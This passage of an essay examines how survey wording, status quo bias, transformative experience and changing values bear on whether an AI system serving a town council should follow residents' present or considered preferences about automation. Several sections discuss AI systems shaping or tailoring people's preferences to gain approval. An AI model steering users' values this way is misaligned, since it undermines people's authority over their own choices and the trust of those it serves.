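In 2025, a writer paid a commercial polling service to survey Americans, to find out how far opinion in the San Francisco Bay Area differs from opinion elsewhere. One question described a world in which everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still live well, while robots did whatever people didn't want to do. The pollster expected more than 80% to say this would make the world better, but only 51% did.

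The pollster suspected that the robots had reminded people of losing their jobs, and rewrote the question so that goods appeared by magic and nobody lost anything. Support for this version was lower. In another version, the pollster left out both robots and magic and asked whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much, adjusted for inflation.

| Version | In favour | Opposed | Neither |
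|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do the unwanted work | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Goods appear by magic | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Everyone earns ten times as much | 39% | 19% | 42% |

The facts changed somewhat along with the wording, so framing may not explain the whole difference. A person who earns ten times as much may still have to work, so somebody who thinks that work gives life meaning could favour higher incomes and oppose a world where work is optional. Others may have suspected that prices would rise too, although the question said the increase was adjusted for inflation. The robot and magic versions come closer to describing the same world, and there the new wording lowered support by 13 points. But a world with magic may also be harder to take seriously.

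Many respondents may not have taken the robots very seriously either. In mid-2025, only 25% of respondents to another of these polls thought that AI better than humans would ever be possible, though the figure rose to 35% about half a year later. Someone who thinks a scenario is impossible may say no to it to mean that it won't happen.

The polls on living forever show how hard this is to overcome. When asked whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the option of changing their minds, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% weren't sure. Because people who explained their answers often mentioned overpopulation and inequality, the pollster ran a version in which both problems had been solved, but the results barely changed.

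The pollster guessed that the objections had more to do with a general feeling about the idea than with any particular problem. The percentages fit that explanation, but they also fit two others. People may have noticed the assurance and not believed it, or they may have thought the question was only about themselves, in which case overpopulation was not very relevant because one extra person wouldn't cause it.

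Answers could depend a good deal on whether a question concerns the respondent or the whole world. In the question about living forever, people said what they would choose for themselves, while in the robot question they judged whether the world would be better or worse. A person might want an unlimited holiday and still worry about what would happen if everyone took one. The council has to decide which it wants to know, because the same resident could answer "Would you give up your job?" and "Should the town automate?" differently.

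People's answers also depend on how they would get a benefit. Only 27% favoured being preserved after death so that doctors could revive them a few decades later to live forever, and 46% were opposed. The benefit is much the same as in the question to which 66% said yes, but here people would have to die first and trust strangers to look after their bodies. The hall's story starts after the layoffs, so it leaves out the corresponding part of automation.

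These were informal polls, so their numbers need some caution. The respondents answer online surveys for gift cards. The polling service adjusted the results to match census figures, but this can't correct for every way such people differ from the rest of the country. The pollster didn't name the service because its terms forbade it. A few hundred people seem to have answered each question. If 200 people answered each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the robot and magic versions is about 10 points, ignoring the extra uncertainty from the adjustment. The 13-point gap is therefore probably more than noise, but the difference between 38% and 39% could easily be noise. The pollster wrote the later versions after seeing a surprising result, so respondents weren't randomly assigned to wordings as they would be in a planned experiment.

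Even with better polling, the council couldn't use results like these to discredit surveys and keep the hall. A detailed scenario involves far more choices of wording than a single question does. If the word "magic" can reduce support for a proposal, a script that lasts all day could have a larger effect. The results make it unwise to rely on a single wording, whether of a ten-second question or an eight-hour scenario.

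### The experience machine

The resident's no may also reflect status quo bias, a preference for the current state because it is current, beyond what its merits or the drawbacks of changing explain. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated the bias in 1988 with hypothetical decisions, some of them about investing money. Xiao, Lam and colleagues, who revisited these experiments, explain that one version presented all options on an equal footing, while the other presented one option as already in place. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* reports that people chose an option significantly more often when it was the status quo. The paper also suggests that some of today's resistance to drugs and devices that improve thinking could have the same source, and points out that some countries once banned coffee.

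The bias is fairly easy to recognise in choices about hypothetical investments, because people are unlikely to be deeply attached to them. It is much harder to recognise when people are deciding whether to give up the life they have. Philosophers have argued about such a case since 1974, when Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Users would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in. Many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

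Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students (84%) preferred to stay in reality. But many of those who refused seem to have been responding to a different scenario from Nozick's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of them rejected one of the scenario's stipulations, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down when the text implied that it worked perfectly. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick specified that everyone else could plug in too.

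Philosophical training doesn't seem to help much. In a 2018 study described in the same encyclopedia, Guido Löhr looked for people who had rejected a stipulation or added something that the scenario didn't contain. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had done so. Which answers should be classified this way is open to dispute. Weijers counted students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having an overactive imagination, but according to the encyclopedia, the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

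A philosopher testing whether pleasure is all that matters has good reason to discard an answer based on fear that the experience machine will break down. But the council can only promise, not stipulate, that the monthly payments will continue for fifteen years. A resident who doubts that promise hasn't misunderstood the exercise, and her doubt may be the most useful thing she tells the council. The council should still record it separately from any objection to the automated town itself, because a guarantee fund might remove her doubt without addressing her wish to be needed.

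The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether people refuse Nozick's machine out of attachment to reality or to the status quo. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives in such a machine and could now unplug, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. If people simply valued reality, they should want to leave. When the scenario gave no details of their real life, 54% wanted to leave, compared with 13% when they were really in a maximum security prison and 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

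De Brigard took these results to mean that people are reluctant to give up the life they know, whether it is real or not. But only 24 students answered each version. The 54% is 13 people, and with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about three quarters. The students also can't have cared only about the status quo, or prison and Monaco would have been equally unattractive. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that the reversed case moves the status quo into the machine rather than removing it, so any bias now favours staying there.

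The same could happen to the resident. After a day in the automated town, she might treat it as her current state, and the bias would then favour automation if she were asked whether to "go back" to paid work. One day is probably too short for a strong effect, but an organiser who wanted her to choose automation would have reason to phrase the question that way.

Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked roughly 80 students what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on his family and friends. About 55% recommended the machine, compared with 16% who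 accepted Nozick's original offer for themselves.

Weijers changed several things to get this shift of about 40 points, though it is often cited as evidence of status quo bias. *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) breaks the shift into steps. Rewriting Nozick's case to remove distractions, while still asking students about themselves, accounts for 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead adds 12, and splitting the stranger's past between reality and the machine adds another 12.

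Only the split past directly targets attachment to the status quo, but students also learn from it that the machine has suited Boris better than reality has, which is a reason to recommend it whatever he is used to. Choosing for a stranger may reduce bias too, but it also spares students from having to imagine losing anyone they love. Attachment to the status quo might therefore explain 12 points, 24 points, or fewer than 12.

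Rowland tested a version in which half of Boris's best experiences happened in reality, and he will be equally happy whether he chooses the machine or reality. Of 81 people, 73 (90%) said that he should choose reality. The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. But Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. If many people had been indifferent, more should also have chosen the machine.

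Together, the results suggest that many people value both pleasure and contact with reality and will trade one for the other. Rowland's version can't show how much pleasure they would give up for reality, because happiness is equal in both options and even a slight preference for reality is enough to decide the answer. In Weijers's version, the machine was far more enjoyable, and about half the students thought the extra enjoyment was worth losing contact with reality for Boris.

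Even changing how the experiences are delivered can have a large effect on answers. According to the encyclopedia, when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that provides pleasant experiences, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Taking a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank. It also leaves people in contact with the world around them, so this version changed some of the facts as well as the wording, as the magic version in the polls did.

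### When attachment is a reason

Weijers follows the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in defining status quo bias as an "inappropriate" preference for things to remain the same. By this definition, preferring the status quo is a bias only when the preference is inappropriate. A person who stays with her husband when she could be with someone slightly more amusing prefers the status quo, but few people would call this an error in her reasoning. Before the council dismisses the resident's refusal as bias, it has to show that she has no good reason to keep what she has.

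Basil Smith raised a version of this objection to De Brigard's experiments in 2011. Students who unplugged would lose every relationship they had ever had, or thought they had, which could explain why many of them chose to stay. The essay *contact with reality* makes a related point about Nozick's machine, that people can't make an informed comparison without knowing about the duties, relationships and opportunities to do good they would have outside it.

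Weijers has moved some way towards this view. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2011) argues that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. By 2018, Weijers was running new surveys to test whether most or all of the apparent bias might come from people wanting to keep their relationships. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 58% said they should refuse a permanent place in a machine that served only one person. Another 101 people read the same scenario, except that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and there would be no further contact with them inside or outside the machine. Of this group, 32% said they should refuse.

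Reality was the status quo in both surveys, yet refusals fell by 26 points when staying in reality no longer meant keeping loved ones. Simple attachment to the status quo does not easily explain that drop. Another possible explanation is that some respondents took their loved ones' choice of the machine as a recommendation. The drop measures how many people changed sides, not how much less they valued reality, and someone who was nearly undecided could change sides after a small loss. Weijers's comment that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable therefore goes further than the numbers support.

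Some of the 32% who still refused may have valued reality for its own sake, as most of Rowland's respondents apparently did. Others may have been biased towards the status quo or afraid of making a permanent choice. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that people refuse the machine because of psychological factors, including risk aversion and status quo bias. But caution about an irreversible change isn't always a bias. A person who knows roughly how good her present life is, and has only a promise about the alternative, has some reason to want more than a small expected improvement before she gives that life up for good.

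In the town, the council can partly separate these motives by asking the resident what she would lose. Suppose she says she would miss the people she sees at work. The council could ask whether she would accept automation if they all kept meeting every morning in a workshop with no customers to serve. If she would, she was attached to the people. If she wouldn't, because the meetings would be pointless, she also cares about being useful. Neither answer looks like a bias, and an AI system that overrode her refusal on the grounds that people always resist change would be ignoring something she values.

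If she instead can't name anything she would lose, or keeps refusing after the council has found a way to preserve everything she names, status quo bias becomes a more likely explanation. Bostrom and Ord have proposed a reversal test to check for this bias. But the council shouldn't settle on this explanation too quickly. Weijers acknowledges that the reasons people write down may not be the real causes of their choices, which can be unconscious. She may have made up a fluent explanation afterwards, and a resident who can only say that it feels wrong may be responding to a real loss she can't yet put into words.

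## Preferences that living through the change would alter

Suppose the council fixed all the hall's faults, so that the forecast was right in every detail, the actors quarrelled as often as real neighbours do, and the organisers favoured no answer. The resident might still leave without knowing what living that way for fifteen years would be like for her. Even if she did know, living through those years might change what she wanted.

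The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes these two effects, though they often occur together. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting durian for the first time, which teaches people what the fruit is like and how much they value it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences, values or goals. Such a change need not teach the person anything new, as the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) points out.

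Paul's main example is becoming a parent, which tends both to teach people what an experience is like and to change what they care about, but one can happen without the other. Someone who had already spent two years in a place without paid work would know how the days feel, and might still gradually come to care less about being useful. Better scenarios can reduce ignorance about what the days would be like, but the council would still have to decide whose values should be used to judge the result.

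Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that someone who doesn't know what an outcome is like has no value to give it. But Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her as accepting that people can sometimes decide rationally to have a child. She rules out deciding by imagining what it would be like and assigning values on that basis, which is what the hall exists to help people do.

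### Can people find out beforehand?

Several philosophers think Paul underrates what people can learn beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives someone some evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that a person who learned enough in this way has already had the transformative experience. Her reply is consistent, but it means we can't say whether a change will be transformative without knowing who will go through it. Pensioners in the town may already know a lot about free time that the resident doesn't.

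Others blame weak imaginations. Kind suggests that someone who can imagine babysitting can work up from there towards parenthood. Arpaly thinks people often just overlook details, such as that coffee drunk by a giraffe would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. If Arpaly is right, a good scenario could help a great deal, because the organisers can supply the details. This line of argument is weakest where people have nothing similar to build on, as when someone gains a new sense. Living in a town without paid work is probably closer to parenthood than to gaining a new sense, but living for centuries or sharing one's mind with machines may not be.

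People rarely need to imagine the future perfectly. Vogt (2026), in *Deliberative Imagination*, argues that imagination can support a good decision if it is accurate enough for the purpose, as when someone judges whether she can climb the stairs to the seventh floor. But Vogt allows that it is more plausible to call imagination unreliable for some high-stakes decisions, in which people have to imagine themselves after they have changed.

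Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can choose rationally even if they don't know what an experience will be like. They imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a positive experience that nobody can describe. Anyone who knows this has good reason to look. Paul replies that a person who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like, and that people who want to make personally important decisions authentically have to judge for themselves how valuable each outcome would be. Paul's reply seems fair for a would-be parent, but it has less force for a council, which has to justify its decision to everyone and would be right to care how people in other automated towns had fared.

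Moss raises a more practical difficulty about relying on other people's reports. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50%. The council has no other town to ask at present, but if it did, it would have the same trouble using that town's reports if the office workers there were delighted and the bakers miserable.

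### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists have studied a related question called affective forecasting, which means predicting how one will feel. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a tenure decision, and compared the forecasts with reports from people who had already received theirs. The forecasters expected the unhappiness of being denied tenure to last longer than it seems to have lasted for people who were denied it.

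Part of the gap between predicted and actual feelings may come from how the questions are worded. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) points out that researchers often ask people how they will feel about an event, but later ask how they feel in general, when the event may not be on their minds. When both questions were about the event, people predicted the strength of their feelings more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert have since defended the original finding, so the size of the error is still in dispute. The resident may be right that she'll be sad whenever she thinks about the closed bakery, but overestimate how often she'll think about it.

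The evidence from research on illness and disability is less clear than people suggest when they cite it to show that humans get used to almost anything. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) asked 29 people paralysed in accidents, 22 lottery winners and a comparison group of 22 to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, hardly more than the comparison group's 3.82, but the accident victims averaged 2.96, which was clearly lower. Nobody had measured the victims' happiness before their accidents, so the study couldn't show how far they had recovered.

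In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2007) compared people's happiness before and after they became disabled, using data on 679 people from a German panel survey and 272 from a British one. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and then recovered little. This does not support the popular belief that people adapt almost completely to disability.

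Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) got a more positive result in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people recorded their moods several times a day. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to feel much worse. This result and the previous one may both be correct, since someone can be in a good mood most of the time and still be less satisfied with her life.

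The closest evidence for the town concerns unemployment. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 people in Germany. Those who lost their jobs became less satisfied with their lives, and on average they had only partly recovered even after finding work again. But they had lost their wages in a country where most people still had jobs, while the resident would receive a monthly share and many others around her would also be out of work. The study therefore can't predict how she would feel, but it is a reason not to assume that she would get used to it.

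None of this work shows whether people's values changed. A man who is as happy as he was before his accident may have found new ways to get what he always wanted, or he may now want other things.

### Choosing from inside one's present values

Long before Paul, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit asked in *Opting* how a person could choose rationally between lives that would each give them different values. She uses "opting" for a decision that a person knows they can't take back and knows is likely to transform their beliefs and desires. Someone who opts also goes on judging the life they have against the one they turned down. Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne may be an example.

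On the usual account, a rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires, given her beliefs. Someone who makes a life-changing decision carefully can meet that standard when she decides. But the decision then replaces many of the beliefs and desires that made it rational, and she can't tell beforehand what the new ones will be. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual account is inadequate for such decisions, without concluding that the people who make them are irrational.

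*Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit 2006), a later version of the essay, describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. He had a child, became boring in the same way and was happy. Beforehand he did not want to have the preferences he would acquire, but afterwards he approved of having them. Ullmann-Margalit answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

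Ullmann-Margalit limits opting to personal decisions and explicitly excludes those that officials make for other people, so the council's vote is not a case of opting. A resident who voted no and lost would be more like someone pushed into a new life by a war or a stock market crash.

Ullmann-Margalit offers one reasonable strategy, which is to break a big decision into small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before emigrating. The council could automate one trade at a time. But this risks what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting, where people make a series of small decisions and see only in retrospect that these settled the course of their lives. If closing one training course makes it easier to close the next, the council could end up automating the town without ever having decided to.

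Small steps also don't remove the problem of changing values. Living through three trials may have started to change the resident, so she may judge the fourth by somewhat different values from those she held when she agreed to the first. She will probably find the last step easy. That could be because she has learned that automation suits her, or because she has gradually lost the values that would have led her to object.

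### Why later contentment may prove little

Fifteen years on, the council could ask residents whether they are glad the town automated, and most might say yes. Philosophers have long been suspicious of some answers like that. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which means he stops wanting something because he can't have it. Elster contrasts him with people who deliberately train themselves to want what is within reach. The fox doesn't notice the change in what he wants, so his indifference is poor evidence that he is better off without grapes.

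Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. A government that relied on their lack of complaint would have left their water supply as it was. Nussbaum therefore wants governments to consider what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are.

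But people can also come to like what is available because they pay closer attention to it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, imagines a successful lawyer who develops dementia and now values colouring in pictures and dancing to a stereo above all else. She may have found joys that she was once too busy to notice, though others may dismiss her wishes as what is left of a diminished person. Pettigrew does not extend this defence to preferences that people form under oppression.

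A former baker who tells the council that she loves her garden may have discovered that she enjoys gardening, or she may have talked herself out of wanting to be needed because nobody needs her bread. The council has no easy way to tell which. It can't offer her the old job back to see whether the wish to be needed returns, because after fifteen years the ovens are gone and her customers buy from the machines.

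People's contentment after a change may not show that the change was the better choice, even when nothing is wrong with how the contentment arose. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) examines the idea that policies should leave people better off by their own judgement. For some life-changing decisions this standard gives no unique answer, because people might be happy with either choice. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) noted that a nudge, which steers people's choices without forcing them, can produce the preferences they have afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) observes that people may then approve of the nudge only because their values have changed. An AI system that shaped residents' tastes could win their approval in the same way.

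Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, uses an example to show where the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" goes wrong. Deborah wants a child but has a virus that, if she conceives now, will very probably cause her child to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, without that risk. Either way, she will love the child she has and be equally glad of her choice. Her future gladness therefore favours neither option, although her present values clearly favour waiting.

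Gladness also rests on the wrong comparison. A person who is glad uses the values she ended up with to judge both the life she has and the one she didn't get. Pettigrew thinks she should instead judge each life by the values she would have in it. He illustrates this with two pills that alter people's tastes. Pill A makes someone love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, but she gets only the sorbet. Pill B makes her hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and she gets the ice cream. After pill A she will wish she had the ice cream, and after pill B she will be relieved that she didn't get the sorbet. Pill A is still obviously the better choice, because she gets a dessert she loves.

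So the council learns little that bears on its decision by asking residents whether they are glad. It would learn more by asking how well their lives are going and comparing their answers with its best estimate of how well those lives would have gone with paid work.

### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. Her present self is like the head of a university department, who makes the decisions for now and will later hand over to somebody else. She relies on her current beliefs about what will happen, but for values she takes a weighted average across her selves. The value of an option a is

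V(a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | a) Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>s,i</sub> U<sub>s,i</sub>(a).

Here s is a way things might turn out, P(s | a) is how likely she now thinks s is if she chooses a, and U<sub>s,i</sub>(a) is the value her self at time i would put on s. That self's weight is α<sub>s,i</sub>, and the weights for each s add up to one.

Suppose the resident is certain what will happen and counts just two selves, her present one and a future one. Staying with paid work is worth 8 to both, since it wouldn't change her values. Automation is worth 3 to her now and 10 to the self it would create. If her present self has weight w, then

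V(stay) = 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8,

V(change) = 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w.

Automation is the better choice only if 10 − 7w is more than 8, so w must be below 2/7, or about 0.29. With equal weights, automation is worth 6.5, so she should refuse it, even though she would be delighted with it later.

Equal weights can also give the opposite answer if she counts more selves. With one present self and two future ones, automation is worth 7.67 and still loses. With three future selves, it is worth 8.25 and wins. Fifteen years don't contain a fixed number of selves, so whoever applies the equal-weight rule can change the outcome by choosing how many to count.

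Automation is harder to justify if it might not change her values as predicted. Let p be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise she would go on valuing it at 3. If the weights are the same in both cases, V(change) = 3 + 7p(1 − w). Even if her present self were given no weight, p would have to be above 5/7, or about 71%. The research on affective forecasting gives her little reason to be that confident.

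The calculation also assumes that a 10 means the same to her future self as it does to her today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Paul: such comparisons may not be possible, and Pettigrew treats people's future selves as if they were third parties. Pettigrew has proposed ways to relate the two scales, but small errors in doing so can change the result. If the future self's 10 were really worth 8.5 on the present scale, the calculation would favor automation only if w were below 1/11.

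### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew leaves the weights largely to the present self. In a later summary, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he writes that this self owes something to her future selves, because her decision affects them, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for her. One of his examples, Blandine, spent years practising and studying to become a musician, then abruptly came to prefer physics. Without that effort she would not have a university place to accept, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give her old ambition some weight, though many philosophers would give it none. A baker in the town might likewise feel that she owes something to her past self, who got up at four every morning to learn the trade.

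Pettigrew also suggests that selves whose values are close to the present self's may deserve more weight. He has good reason to want such a rule. Someone who lives under oppression could work to reduce it or learn to approve of it. With equal weights, learning to approve is the better choice if it makes her future self contented enough, a result that Pettigrew calls monstrous in some cases. Under the proposed rule, the gap between 3 and 10 would itself be a reason to give the resident's future self less weight, which would make automation harder to justify.

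Giving less weight to later selves whose values differ more from a person's present ones protects people from betraying their principles, but it protects bad values as well as good ones. A man who thinks his daughters shouldn't go to school would have a reason to discount the later self who had learned better. Closeness to present values can't be the only test unless those values are already good.

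The resident has some standing to decide for her later selves, but it is much less clear that anyone else does. If the council or the AI system's designer can choose w after seeing the numbers, it can pick the outcome it prefers, since 0.3 keeps the bakery open and 0.25 closes it. Letting the future self choose wouldn't be neutral either, because the self who values automation at 10 exists only if the town automates. The fairest arrangement seems to be for the council to ask residents to set their own weights before they see the results. Present preferences would still influence those weights, though, because people attached to their current outlook will tend to give it most of the weight.

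Pettigrew's discussion of living wills suggests a limit on what others may do. Someone with advanced dementia may misjudge the consequences of her choices, and carers can help her judge them. But they should be very slow to impose values she doesn't hold, including ones she used to hold. By the same reasoning, the council may correct the resident's beliefs about her monthly share, but it would need a much stronger justification to replace her values with those of a person she might become.

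### Telling change from noise

The selves in Pettigrew's examples know what they want, but real people give different answers to the same question within a week. Some of that variation is response instability and doesn't mean the person has become a new self.

Keswani and colleagues measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a new order each time so that people wouldn't remember them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions, on average about two days apart.

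People changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the advantages were more evenly divided. They were also less consistent if they took more features into account, and somewhat less consistent if they took longer to answer. This last result may be evidence against the idea that more thinking produces more settled answers, or it may just mean that people spend longer on cases they find hard.

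These percentages measure how often someone departs from her own more common answer. Two of her answers will differ from each other more often than that: if she departs from her usual answer with probability q each time, independently, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 11% when q is 6% and 32% when q is 20%. About a third of the Japanese rice consumers in each group switched policies. Many of them might therefore have switched even without any discussion, though the comparison is rough because they had four options instead of two.

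Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much each feature mattered to that person. A person's models were slightly less similar the further apart the sessions were (ρ = −0.12). The researchers then sorted people into four groups by whether their answers were more or less steady than the median, and whether their models were.

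| Answers | Model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Started with few features and relied more on the main one |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Started with more features, then also simplified |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their importance |

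The 196 people with steady answers made simpler choices later on. An AI system should follow those later choices only if they came from reflection rather than fatigue.

The people with unsteady answers may not have formed their preferences yet, in which case an AI system should keep presenting them with cases and wait. Or they may prefer to think through each case afresh because so much is at stake. The system could then follow their current preferences while pointing out any contradictions. Some of the movement in the group of 153 may also have been random. These people answered faster than the 55 whose models held steady, which suggests they deliberated less.

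The group sizes don't show how common instability is, because a split at the median puts about half the people in the less stable group however stable people are overall. But AI models each trained on one person's choices were worse at predicting people in the group of 153, with error rates up to 16 percentage points higher than in the group of 147. In the group of 153, models trained on a single session also mostly became less accurate over time.

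Engineers have some methods that give recent choices more weight, which suits a person who is learning what she thinks, and others that try to filter out noise. If engineers misjudge whether a person's preferences have really changed, giving recent choices more weight would build a tired person's shortcuts into the system, and noise filtering would treat a real change of mind as an error.

The study lasted at most a couple of weeks and used laypeople and imaginary patients. Only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and people who stay in a study may well be more consistent than those who drop out. The study also couldn't have transformed anyone's life, so it measured how much answers vary while a person stays roughly the same. Asking more questions helps with that kind of variation, because random differences tend to cancel out. But if fifteen years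 in the automated town had changed a resident's values, more questions would only give the council a more precise measurement of her new ones.

The AI can't yet estimate how consistent the resident's answers are, because it has never asked her the same question twice under the same conditions.

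## The case for following present preferences

The council could avoid much of this trouble by having the AI act on what the resident says today, which is no. Someone who favours that policy can argue for it from three premises:

1. Only people as they now are can authorise changes to their lives.
2. A considered view has to come from a procedure that someone else designs.
3. An AI system judged by views it can influence gains by influencing them.

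If these claims hold, the resident's present refusal would be the only answer with any authority. Her later preference belongs to someone who doesn't exist yet, and her considered view would come from a process that the council, or the AI itself, could bias.

### Who can say yes

The contented resident of fifteen years from now may never exist, since the town may not automate. If the council automates for her sake, it overrides the present resident, the only one it can ask. Some people want to keep such decisions for themselves. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human", and others wanted it to be neutral. These responses don't show that people's present preferences should always take priority.

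It is also unclear which self counts as the present one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Each instruction reflected her present preference when she gave it. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, people can't bind themselves in advance, which they sometimes have good reason to do. But if it holds Alice to her earlier instruction, it denies her authority over what she eats now.

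The premise is more plausible as a requirement of consent than as a theory of what is good for people. But people can consent to a process without knowing where it will lead, as they do when they start therapy or enrol in a philosophy course. The resident could tell the council today to show her the hall, let her hear the objections and act on whatever she thinks afterwards. She would then have authorised the AI in advance to follow her considered view. So the premise is compatible with following considered views, as long as the council doesn't put her through the process against her will.

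She can also authorise changes only to her own life, but automation would change everyone's. Her neighbour may badly want it, so whether the council keeps paid work or automates, it imposes one person's preference on the other. The authority argument can't settle that dispute, and the council still needs some way of counting votes.

### Who designs the reflection

The second premise is true almost by definition, because somebody has to choose the descriptions that people reflect on and recruit the objectors. Designers may also have purposes of their own. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence the preferences people express so that they fit the mathematical model an engineer has assumed. The motive is reasonable, because an algorithm with the wrong model learns the wrong preferences from people's answers. Still, this means adapting people's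 answers to the algorithm instead of changing the algorithm.

Small design choices can have large effects. The experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) kept an AI's recommendation, its evidence and the order of the conversation the same, and varied whether the AI tied its arguments to the participant's own circumstances. When it did, reconsideration rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation roughly doubled. Participants noticed the tailoring and reported that it had influenced them more. Yet their ratings of the AI didn't detectably change on any of seven measures, including trust and perceived correctness. An organiser who tailored arguments in the hall might therefore persuade many residents without a drop in trust that would alert the council. But the tailored arguments may also have been better, since a person's circumstances are often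 relevant to her decision.

Someone designed the phone survey too, which weakens this premise as a defence of present preferences. Kanwal and Tran distinguish an AI's actions from the "interaction structure", which designers and institutions control and which covers how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input. A ten-second question has such a structure, as does an eight-hour visit. An organiser has more opportunities to steer people in the hall, but someone there also has time to point out what the organiser has left out. The premise gives the council a reason to be careful about who runs either procedure, but no clear reason to prefer the survey.

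### A model in which preferences can change

The third premise concerns incentives, and Carroll and colleagues introduced the formalism that researchers now use to state it. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. The model has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step and never changes. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that yields the most reward on average.

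In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, it can. The model is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R<sub>θ</sub>⟩,

where Θ is the set of mental states the person might be in, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. For each such state θ there is a reward function R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′), which gives her score, while she is in that state, for a step in which action a takes the world from s to s′. The transition function becomes

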